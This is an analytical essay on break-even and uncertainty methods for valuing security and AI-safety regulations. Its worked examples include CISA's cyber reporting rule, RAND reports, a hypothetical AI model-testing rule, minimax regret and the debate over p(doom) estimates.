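Break-even analysis can also count against a security measure. In a 2011 paper, Mark Stewart and John Mueller, longtime critics of the cost of counterterrorism, estimated an annual cost of $1.2 billion for full-body scanners at American airports. On average assumptions, the scanners would be worthwhile only if terrorists would otherwise mount more than one attack from US airports every two years. Few people would find that rate plausible, so the threshold is useful even though nobody knows the true probability.

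In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart applied the same reasoning to the increase in annual homeland security spending, which they estimated at roughly $75 billion. Small attacks like the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square would justify the whole increase only if the country faced 1,667 of them a year, more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart are right that such attacks cannot justify the whole increase, but their calculation does not rule out justifying it by much larger attacks.

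### The cyber incident reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a reporting rule. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would require organizations in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organizations and to cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, or roughly $236 million a year. Industry would bear a little over half of that, and the government the rest.

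CISA could not put a money value on the benefits and turned to break-even analysis. Dividing $236 million by some well-known loss estimates, which are not CISA's own scenarios, shows how undemanding the required reductions can look:

| Loss | Amount | What the reporting rule would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| All malicious cyber activity against the US in 2016, as estimated by White House economists | $57 billion to $109 billion | Prevent 0.2% to 0.4% of yearly losses |
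| The 2017 NotPetya attack, worldwide | About $10 billion | Prevent one such attack every 42 years |
| The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, counting only its parent company's costs | About $3.1 billion | Prevent one such attack every 13 years |

Preventing even 0.4 percent of losses is harder than it sounds, because a report does not help the organization that has already been attacked. Reports prevent losses only if CISA recognizes a pattern and warns other organizations, and those organizations act before the attackers reach them. CISA therefore needs evidence on each step, such as how often earlier warnings arrived in time. Because some companies already report incidents to other regulators, CISA can count only the benefit of the additional information.

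Most critics objected to the rule's reach rather than the break-even calculation. Business groups complained that it duplicated other reporting requirements and would make companies fill in forms while they were still responding to an attack. Members of Congress who had worked on the law said the proposal covered more organizations and incidents than they had intended. The rule's reach also affects the calculation, because a rule that covered only the largest operators might preserve most of the useful warnings at a fraction of the cost.

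Congress required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed the deadline and moved its target to May 2026 to allow time to reduce the rule's burden and its overlap with other rules. Organizations have no duty to report under the act until a final rule takes effect. An agency that cites CIRCIA as a precedent should therefore say that these figures come from the 2024 proposal.

### RAND's test for AI disasters

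Brian Jackson and Dave Frelinger applied this approach to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), a RAND report. They ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They also developed the scenarios mentioned earlier, in which AI incidents cost from millions to billions of dollars. Jackson has since noted that even the largest of these fall well below a national catastrophe.

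Using moderate disasters in the analysis makes the results easier to check. An agency that justifies a measure by the risk of a $2 billion incident has to claim that such incidents are fairly common, and it will soon find out if they are not. But with this approach the agency may reject a measure whose main value is preventing something much worse.

Prevention, mitigation and response also break even in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident causes $2 billion in damage:

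- A prevention program that costs $100 million a year must stop one incident every 20 years.
- A mitigation program at the same cost stops no incidents but reduces the damage from each by a quarter, or $500 million. It breaks even if an incident happens at least once every five years.
- A response team costs $10 million a year on standby and another $200 million when it is called out, and it also reduces the damage by $500 million. It saves a net $300 million per incident, so it breaks even if one happens at least once every 30 years.

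In this example, the response team is the safest choice for an agency that thinks incidents may be rare, because most of the team's cost arises only if an incident happens. It would be a poor choice against a disaster that spreads too fast for anyone to respond.

Jackson argues that countries should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents, and that the case for it grows as incidents become more severe and spread more easily between systems. He wants companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to take part, and cites civil defense and the preparedness programs that followed September 11 as models. Many such measures would be useful even without AI incidents, as a backup payment system would be after a storm. If a program costs $100 million a year and provides $60 million a year in benefits during storms and ordinary outages, it breaks even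 if it also avoids $40 million a year in losses from AI incidents, the equivalent of one $2 billion incident every 50 years.

### A $10 billion research program

RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) applies break-even analysis to a $10 billion national investment. Research is harder to assess than a regulation because the government pays upfront and may get nothing useful.

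Analysts can calculate some thresholds from the cost alone. A $10 billion program breaks even against the $18 trillion catastrophe if it lowers the total probability by 1 in 1,800 over the years in which its results are useful. If the benefit arrives ten years after the spending, the required reduction rises to about 1 in 1,340 at a discount rate of 3 percent, or 1 in 915 at 7 percent. To break even by preventing incidents that cost $1 billion each, the program would have to prevent 10 if the benefits came immediately, and between 13 and 20 if they came after ten years.

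The chance of failure raises these thresholds. Suppose the research has a 50 percent chance of producing a working safeguard, and there is a 50 percent chance that developers then adopt it. The program then has a 25 percent chance of doing any good, so to break even it must achieve four times as much when it succeeds. Without a delay, a successful program would have to lower the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 450.

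Safer AI might also pay for itself through economic growth. If more trustworthy systems raised US output by 0.01 percent, or about $3 billion a year, the program would recover its cost in a little over three years, even if it prevented no catastrophe. That argument requires evidence that a lack of trust is keeping companies from adopting AI. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI used AI agents at least moderately, though only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Some companies evidently deploy agents before they have good safeguards, so better safeguards may reduce accidents more than they increase adoption.

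### When the loss is large enough to justify anything

A break-even threshold falls as the assumed loss grows, and the method doesn't limit the loss an analyst can assume. If an analyst multiplied the VSL by the whole US population and used the result, $4,420 trillion, the testing rule would break even by reducing the probability of the loss by about 1 in 9 million. Almost nobody could show that a rule falls short of that threshold. The threshold would also hide a misuse of the VSL, since readers would see the probability but not the impossible dollar figure behind it.

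Even in careful work, a break-even threshold can look lenient when it is very demanding. Jones (2025) argues that if a 1 percent risk of death would materialize over the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Five percent of GDP is about $4,250 per person a year, or $85,000 over twenty years. At Jones's value of life, removing the whole risk is worth $100,000 per person, so before discounting, the program breaks even only if it eliminates 85 percent of the risk.

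To guard against this, an agency should fix its loss scenarios before it calculates the threshold, and include at least one on a scale that has happened before. It should also apply the method to the extra cost of each stricter version of a rule. Suppose a milder testing rule costs $200 million a year and removes 8 percent of the risk, while the full rule costs $500 million and removes 10 percent. For an $18 trillion loss:

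| | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder rule | $200 million | 8% | 1 in 7,200 |
| Full rule | $500 million | 10% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Going from the milder rule to the full one | $300 million | 2% | 1 in 1,200 |

If the baseline were 1 in 2,000, the full rule would pass when compared with no rule. But the agency should choose the milder rule, because the extra $300 million that the full rule costs would bring too little extra benefit.

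Opponents of a rule can fairly use the same arithmetic. If testing delayed a model that helps defenders, and the delay raised the yearly probability of the $18 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 36,000, the expected harm would equal the rule's entire compliance cost. An agency that justifies a rule by a tiny reduction in risk therefore has to consider whether the rule could also increase risk by a similar amount.

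### When many rules claim the same disaster

Each agency can calculate its own threshold as if no other rule existed. REAL ID and the passport rule were both meant to keep terrorists from using false identities, and an attack prevented by one could not be prevented again by the other. If the rules are analyzed separately, both could be justified by the same avoided attack.

The same could happen with AI. Model testing, chip export controls, DNA screening and research funding might each be credited with removing a tenth of the risk of the same catastrophe. If 20 measures each remove a tenth of the risk left by the others, the last one removes only 1.4 percent of the original risk. If that last measure costs $500 million, it breaks even at an original risk of about 1 in 490, rather than 1 in 3,600.

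The White House review office could prevent this by keeping a shared account for each type of catastrophe. Each agency would enter the risk reduction it claims, and the next agency would have to start from the remaining risk. The account would also set a ceiling on total spending. With a baseline of 0.1 percent a year and an $18 trillion loss, the expected loss is $18 billion a year, so even eliminating the risk would justify spending at most $18 billion a year across all measures. Measures that depend on each other need a joint entry. If testing reduces risk only when another rule lets officials act on the results, assessing the two separately would give both the wrong value.

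### Deciding whether a threshold is plausible

Most people can't tell whether 1 in 3,600 a year is high or low, so the agency's most important step is to compare the threshold with a more familiar risk. The $18 trillion catastrophe would kill about as many Americans as COVID-19 did, and pandemics that severe have come roughly once a century. The testing rule therefore breaks even if an AI catastrophe of that size is at least one thirty-sixth as likely as such a pandemic, assuming the rule removes a tenth of the risk.

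Expert forecasts can show which thresholds are in dispute. For a $1 trillion loss and the same effect size, the testing rule breaks even at a baseline probability of 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent a year. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, some answers were far below that threshold and others were above it, so whether the rule is justified depends on which respondents are right. Their question covered outbreaks anywhere in the world, including those in which AI played no part, so the probability that matters for the rule is lower. An agency could ask its own panel only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. That is easier to answer than a question about the exact probability, and the agency can follow up with questions about the evidence.

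The estimated size of the loss also needs evidence. Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version of the Treasury's terrorism insurance exercise. It would suit break-even analysis well because insurers would need to estimate only the size of the loss, not its probability.

The effect size will usually remain the weakest input, and break-even analysis does not improve it. If the testing rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, the baseline probability of the $18 trillion loss must be 1 in 36 a year for the rule to break even, a figure that many people who worry about AI would reject. The agency should say how much of the risk it believes the rule removes and what tests or incidents support that belief. It should also name the results that would change its mind, such as a trial in which the required tests missed most of the dangerous abilities that researchers had hidden in a model.

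## Reporting uncertainty without false precision

Once an agency has rough ranges for the probability of a catastrophe and the effect of a rule, it can show how the benefit varies across them. For the testing rule, one reasonable set of ranges gives a yearly benefit between $9 million and $54 billion, with an average of $4.6 billion. Publishing only the average would be *false precision*, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows.

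### Inputs, models and values

Analysts can be unsure about the inputs to a calculation, the model that combines them, and the value judgments behind it. The report needs to treat each kind of uncertainty separately.

*Input uncertainty* is uncertainty about the value of a number, such as the baseline probability. Analysts report it as a range or a distribution, and show how the result changes when they vary each input. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making*, a review of published studies, found that a significant number varied their inputs but very few went further and gave intervals from a full simulation.

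*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about the calculation itself, which may omit a route to the harm or treat linked steps as independent. Analysts can address it by running a second model with a different structure and publishing both results, since widening the range for each input does not fix a missing step.

*Value uncertainty* concerns questions that data cannot settle, such as how much future people or foreigners should count. The choice of discount rate is partly such a question. Suppose that spending $500 million today would produce an expected benefit of $4.6 billion in fifty years. That benefit has a present value of about $1.0 billion at 3 percent and $155 million at 7 percent. An analyst who averaged the two would report about $600 million, and the spending would appear to pass a cost-benefit test, although anyone who accepts the 7 percent rate would reject it. An agency should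 show a separate result for each position. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2026) describes research in which Manski and his co-authors follow the same principle. They let the discount rate vary over the whole interval used in the literature because economists disagree about ethics as well as facts.

### The testing rule as a distribution

The example uses the $18 trillion catastrophe and two uncertain inputs. The baseline probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year and is *log-uniform*, which means that each tenfold step is equally likely. There is a one-third chance that it falls between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, for instance. The effect size is uniform between 5 and 30 percent, so every value in that range is equally likely. Monte Carlo sampling, the method of repeated random draws that SaferAI used, gives these results:

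| Result | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | $9 million |
| 5th percentile | $37 million |
| Median | $0.9 billion |
| Mean | $4.6 billion |
| 95th percentile | $23 billion |
| Highest possible | $54 billion |

The benefit exceeds the rule's $500 million cost in about 58 percent of the draws.

Analysts can check the mean by hand. A log-uniform variable between *a* and *b* has a mean of (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), which here is 0.00999 / 6.91, or about 1 in 690. With the mean effect size of 17.5 percent:

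**0.00145 × 17.5% × $18 trillion ≈ $4.6 billion**

The median probability is the square root of *a* × *b*, or about 1 in 3,160. Combined with the mean effect size, it gives a benefit of about $1.0 billion, close to the median of all the draws.

A few very large results pull the mean far above the median. Only a third of the draws have a probability above 1 in 1,000, but they account for 90 percent of the mean, and almost three-quarters of all draws fall below the mean. The mean is still the figure to compare with the cost, but an agency should print the median beside it so that readers do not mistake $4.6 billion for a typical result.

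None of these figures is a finding about the world, because the analyst chose the range and the range determines the answer:

| Assumed baseline probability | Mean benefit | Draws in which benefit exceeds cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, log-uniform | $4.6 billion | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, log-uniform | $0.7 billion | 38% |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100, log-uniform | $3.4 billion | 44% |
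| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, uniform | $15.8 billion | 98% |

Lowering the top of the range by a factor of ten cuts the mean by 85 percent. Lowering the bottom by the same factor cuts the mean by only a quarter, but the rule then fails in most draws. The last line keeps the original endpoints and makes every probability between them equally likely, which more than triples the mean. An analyst who knows only the endpoints has no evidence for preferring either shape. An agency that uses a distribution like this therefore has to defend its upper limit and shape above all.

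The simulation also assumes that the effect size does not depend on the baseline probability. But if AI is very dangerous, tests may miss its most dangerous abilities. If the effect size were always smallest where the probability was highest, the mean benefit would drop to $2.2 billion. Varying the loss matters about as much. The mean benefit is $2.9 billion with the low HHS value for a death and $6.7 billion with the high one.

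### Manski and "incredible certitude"

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has criticized governments and researchers for decades for publishing exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. He calls the practice "incredible certitude", and in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) he sorted it into types. Several have appeared in the assessment of AI rules:

- *Conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept although it may not be true, such as Deloitte's $40 billion for AI fraud.
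- *Dueling certitudes* are contradictory predictions from different assumptions, like the rival totals for the cost of the EU's AI Act.
- *Wishful extrapolation* projects a trend on untenable assumptions, as California's economists did when they had cybercrime losses growing by half every year for a decade.

Manski's main example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2010 that President Obama's health care laws would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, and journalists mostly reported the figure as fact. Manski wants the office to publish a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considers possible.

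Manski's method starts with the weakest assumptions and adds stronger ones in stages. Suppose that developers have tested 100 models for a dangerous ability and published the results for 70, of which 14 had it. The share of all 100 models with the ability could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the other 30 has it, to 44 percent, if all of them do. An analyst who reports 20 percent (14 out of 70) has assumed that the unpublished results resemble the published ones, although developers may have had reasons to keep some results private. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026).

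Narrowing the range of 14 to 44 percent requires getting the missing results, because testing more models would not help if developers kept withholding the same share. Manski thinks false certainty leads to bad decisions because officials who act as if they already know the answer have no reason to pay for research or to spread their money over several measures.

### How readers understand words and ranges

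Analysts often avoid numbers by writing that a risk is "unlikely" or a "serious possibility". "Serious possibility" appeared in a 1951 American intelligence estimate on a possible invasion of Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, asked his colleagues what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 percent chance.

Officially defining a term such as "very unlikely" does not ensure that readers interpret it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability range to each such term in its reports. When David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from those reports, readers placed the probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" events to be more likely than the definition allows. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when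 the sentence itself included the numbers. An agency should therefore print the number every time it uses such a term, not only in a glossary.

Readers can interpret the same range differently. Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory (2015) found that some people assume every value in a range is equally likely, while others, especially those who are good with numbers, assume the middle is most likely. Including a best estimate or a simple graph reduced the disagreement. For the testing rule, a reader who sees only "$9 million to $54 billion" could take the midpoint of $27 billion as the best guess, although more than 95 percent of the draws are lower.

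In *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (2022), Jessica Hullman suspects that readers round off probabilities in text, and she recommends displays that make uncertainty hard to ignore. For the testing rule, a simple display would be 100 dots, with 58 in one color for results above the cost and 42 in another for results below it.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) note in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that many experts keep quiet about uncertainty because they fear how the public will react. Some of the same researchers later tested whether that fear was justified in experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Numerical ranges reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, while vague verbal statements that a number might be higher or lower reduced it more.

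The information readers need also depends on their decision. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) distinguishes people waiting for a signal to act from people choosing among fixed options. An official deciding whether to suspend a model needs to know how often the warning is false, while one choosing between two versions of a rule needs an estimate of the difference in their effects, with its own range.

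### The climate panel's separate scales

The IPCC faced a similar problem with distant, partly unprecedented harms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010) distinguishes likelihood from confidence. *Likelihood* is a probability, with terms running from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent). *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. For example, we can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent likelihood of landing heads. A forecaster who says 50 percent because nobody knows has very low confidence, and the guidance forbids expressing such ignorance as "about as likely as not".

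The likelihood terms would be useless for an AI catastrophe, since the entire range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 counts as "exceptionally unlikely". But an agency could adopt the guidance's ladder, on which authors report only as much as the evidence supports. The AI examples here are illustrative judgments:

| What the evidence supports | What authors report | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing measurable | The state of the evidence and of expert agreement, with no confidence level | Probability that humans lose control of an AI system |
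| The direction of an effect | Confidence in the direction, if possible | Whether pre-release testing lowers risk |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, with the main assumptions | Loss from a specified attack |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | True fraud losses as a multiple of reported ones |
| A probability or full distribution | The figures, including extreme outcomes, if confidence is high | Lives saved by airbags |

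On this ladder, nobody could present the distribution for the testing rule as a finding, because authors may give a distribution only when they have high confidence. An agency can still publish it as an illustration labeled "low confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues also require a "traceable account" of how authors moved from evidence to conclusion. They suggest that each author write down a judgment before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge and become overconfident.

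### Choosing a rule without a distribution

If an agency cannot defend any probability distribution, it can compare policies across several futures without assigning them probabilities. Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, names runaway AI as a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. In *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet, 2022), he proposes instructing agencies to explain how they chose their scenarios and to consider several formal methods for judging the results.

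One of these is *robust decision making*, a method associated with RAND. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) explains that the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test each policy against many plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the policy to cope with them.

A small version uses the two testing rules compared earlier, a milder one that costs $200 million and removes 8 percent of the risk and a full one that costs $500 million and removes 10 percent. The table gives the *regret* of each choice, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future:

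| Choice | Baseline 1 in 100,000 | Baseline 1 in 2,000 | Baseline 1 in 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $520 million | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Milder rule | $186 million | $0 | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Full rule | $482 million | $120 million | $0 | $482 million |

Manski favors the *minimax-regret* criterion, which selects the choice with the smallest maximum regret, here the full rule. The analyst doesn't need probabilities for the three futures but still has to decide which ones to include. Without the 1-in-100 column, the criterion would select the milder rule, with a maximum regret of $186 million. A robust policy might therefore start with the milder rule and specify in advance which test results or incidents would trigger the full one.

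### When to guard against the worst case

The more cautious *maximin* rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or getting shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who has no idea of the odds should take the second. Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, recommends maximin when three conditions hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the other options could end in disaster. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

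Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes a similar position but emphasizes the benefits lost through caution. In one example, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, a regulator would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. Under minimax regret, the regulator would allow it, because a mistaken ban would forgo $2 billion a year. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not require very large losses.

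Sunstein also answers several objections. Some economists argue that maximin implies unlimited aversion to risk, since a person following it would give up anything to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. He replies that this assumes a known probability, and maximin is meant for cases without one. Others deny that such cases exist, arguing that people reveal a probability whenever they make a choice. He responds that his two dogs' choices also imply probabilities, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty, and so can people. He concedes more to the objection that complete ignorance is rare, and points out that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything it had on eliminating the first few.

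The testing rule meets some of Sunstein's conditions. The worst case without it is catastrophic, and its $500 million cost is a tiny share of national output. A long ban on training new models would be harder to justify this way, because it could sacrifice very large gains in health and income. But the testing rule would only make the worst case less likely, since at least 70 percent of the risk would remain. And an agency that puts the probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 cannot also claim to know nothing about it. Sunstein accepts that strict maximin can demand too much when the possible probabilities are all small. The worst-case argument is therefore better used to favor the stricter of two close options than to replace the cost comparison.

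### Objections to publishing a wide range

An agency can always print a central estimate with its range, though officials often say they need one number. Manski repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson dismissed an economist's range and demanded a single figure. Some uses do require one. The ten-for-one order works like an accounting system and requires a single cost for each rule, but no such system requires a single figure for an uncertain benefit. Manski also finds little support for the claim that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Clinical intolerance of uncertainty is a feature of an anxiety disorder that affects about 3 to 7 percent of people at some point in their lives.

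An official may also want a plain yes or no. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, by scientists at the European Food Safety Authority, says that a word like "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, so decision-makers should define that level first. An agency could define "justified" in the same way, and should do so before it sees the results. The testing rule is justified if the standard is that the mean benefit exceeds the cost, but not if the benefit must exceed the cost in three-quarters of the draws.

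A more serious worry is that opponents will use the low end of the range to defeat the rule, or that the agency will drop the benefit altogether, as the EPA did in 2026. An agency cannot rule this out, but it can reduce the risk by giving costs a range too, so that uncertainty does not count against benefits alone. Hiding the range is also risky, because a commenter can repeat the calculation with a smaller upper limit and ask why the agency never mentioned the result.

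Finally, critics can fairly call a distribution built on guesses false precision if an agency announces a 58 percent chance that the rule is worthwhile and leaves out the alternative ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their own cyber figures, but publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. The same reasoning supports publishing the testing rule's distribution, provided that readers can change the inputs.

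### A checklist for a research submission

A researcher who sends an agency an estimate of AI harm should supply the following items, along with a file that lets outsiders repeat the calculation. The entries for the testing rule are illustrative:

| Item | What to state | Entry for the testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Minimum size, place and AI's part in it | One incident in the United States in which a highly capable AI model materially contributes to a million deaths |
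| Period | Dates, with separate estimates if the risk is changing | Each calendar year from 2028 to 2032 |
| Baseline | Probability without the rule, and the laws and safeguards assumed | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, with current laws and the voluntary safeguards likely to last |
| Effect size | Share of the risk removed, after overlap, coverage, compliance and displacement | 5% to 30% |
| Range | Mean, median, percentiles and results under other assumptions | Mean $4.6 billion, median $0.9 billion, 5th to 95th percentile $37 million to $23 billion; mean $0.7 billion if the probability cannot exceed 1 in 1,000 |
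| Source of each input | Data, model, expert panel or personal judgment, with confidence and financial interests | Baseline and effect size: personal judgment, low confidence. Value per death: DOT and HHS guidance |
| Value choices | Whose losses count, value per death, discount rate, future generations | US residents only; $13 million per death; 3% and 7%; people not yet born left out |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | Specific results, and how far each would move which input | If required tests miss most dangerous abilities planted in a model, the effect size falls below 5% |

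## Whether AI safety researchers should give regulators a probability of catastrophe

The sample submission for the testing rule puts the baseline risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year, based only on personal judgment. Some researchers think giving an agency such a number misleads officials, while others think withholding it leaves them to guess. A reasonable middle course is to give the agency conditional estimates, state whether the risk exceeds a rule's break-even point, and show the reasoning, without offering a single overall probability as an input.

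The argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. People in the field call such an estimate *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom".

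### The case for stating a number

An agency cannot avoid acting on some probability. If the testing rule removes a tenth of the risk of an $18 trillion catastrophe, it breaks even at a baseline risk of 1 in 3,600 a year. Officials who reject the rule because of its cost are treating the risk as lower than that, and officials who adopt it are treating it as higher. Other people can challenge the number only if someone writes it down. Sunstein's point about his dogs limits this argument, since a choice can imply a probability the chooser has no grounds for.

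Probabilities also reveal disagreements that a phrase such as "a serious risk" would hide. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems to forecast losses caused by AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger gives a higher probability to a worse event by an earlier date, so the two forecasts contradict each other.

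People can also see when a stated estimate changes. In an interview transcribed in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith told the podcaster Liron Shapira why his p(doom) had risen tenfold. If Smith had called the danger "real" both before and after, nobody could have measured the change. A summary posted with *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately.

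The last argument for giving a probability is that a harm with no number is left out of totals that still include a policy's costs. This happened when the British government's preferred AI policy came out £351 million worse than doing nothing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against these probabilities in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished it in 2026 with a new preface, as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and called the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

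Their first concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and it cannot do that with a probability the forecaster is unable to justify. They consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*. For AI, researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it.

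AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one scientists use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Some forecasters use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

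**Judgment.** The rest is the forecaster's opinion, and opinions vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a specialist at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether the probability is 0.01 or 1 percent therefore has a reason to report the higher number.

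They also expect published estimates to anchor later ones. Some tournaments reward participants for predicting one another's answers, because the real outcome won't be known for decades. Once the organizers publish a median, it becomes the obvious guess for the next tournament, and the range of answers could narrow without any new evidence.

Their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes such forecasts. They don't ask anyone to stop publishing extinction estimates, but they want policymakers to recognize that these estimates, unlike most forecasts governments use, do not come from a tested method.

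### Borrowed authority and company interests

Other critics worry that the people producing the numbers lack the relevant expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the estimates to late-night talk in a college dormitory and complains that AI researchers know little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come. An expert on training language models may not be an expert on epidemics. The article still warns against dismissing the researchers' concerns, because AI systems often do things their developers did not intend.

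Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, also had money at stake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the company was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, so some people saw his post as a public relations blunder and others as "fear marketing". A company can gain from alarming forecasts if they make its product seem powerful or lead to rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It can also have a motive to understate the risk. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Coxon's claim that executives and researchers hold back in public and are much more candid in private. An agency cannot tell from the number alone which motive influenced it.

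### How defenders of subjective probability reply

Liron Shapira called Narayanan and Kapoor's argument "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in the notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so people can assign one to an event that has never happened and should revise it as evidence arrives. This reply only partly answers the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events. They deny that a government may impose burdens on people because of a belief those people cannot check.

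A reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, where the essay was previously published, made a better reply, that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no reference class for that probability judgment either. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

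They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This fits American rulemaking, in which the agency has to defend its rule. But the argument is about who must produce evidence, and it does not make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

Another reader of Normal Tech argued that analysts can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it, but have no equivalent baseline for AI, because companies make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. Probabilities can still be useful, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because an agency's baseline already includes whatever companies would do anyway. The objection does apply to a single p(doom), which is a poor input because nobody can tell which precautions the forecaster assumed.

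### Answers that stop short of a headline figure

A researcher who distrusts p(doom) can still tell an agency something useful. For instance, someone who would not choose between 1 and 20 percent over a decade might say with some confidence that the yearly risk is above the break-even point of 1 in 3,600.

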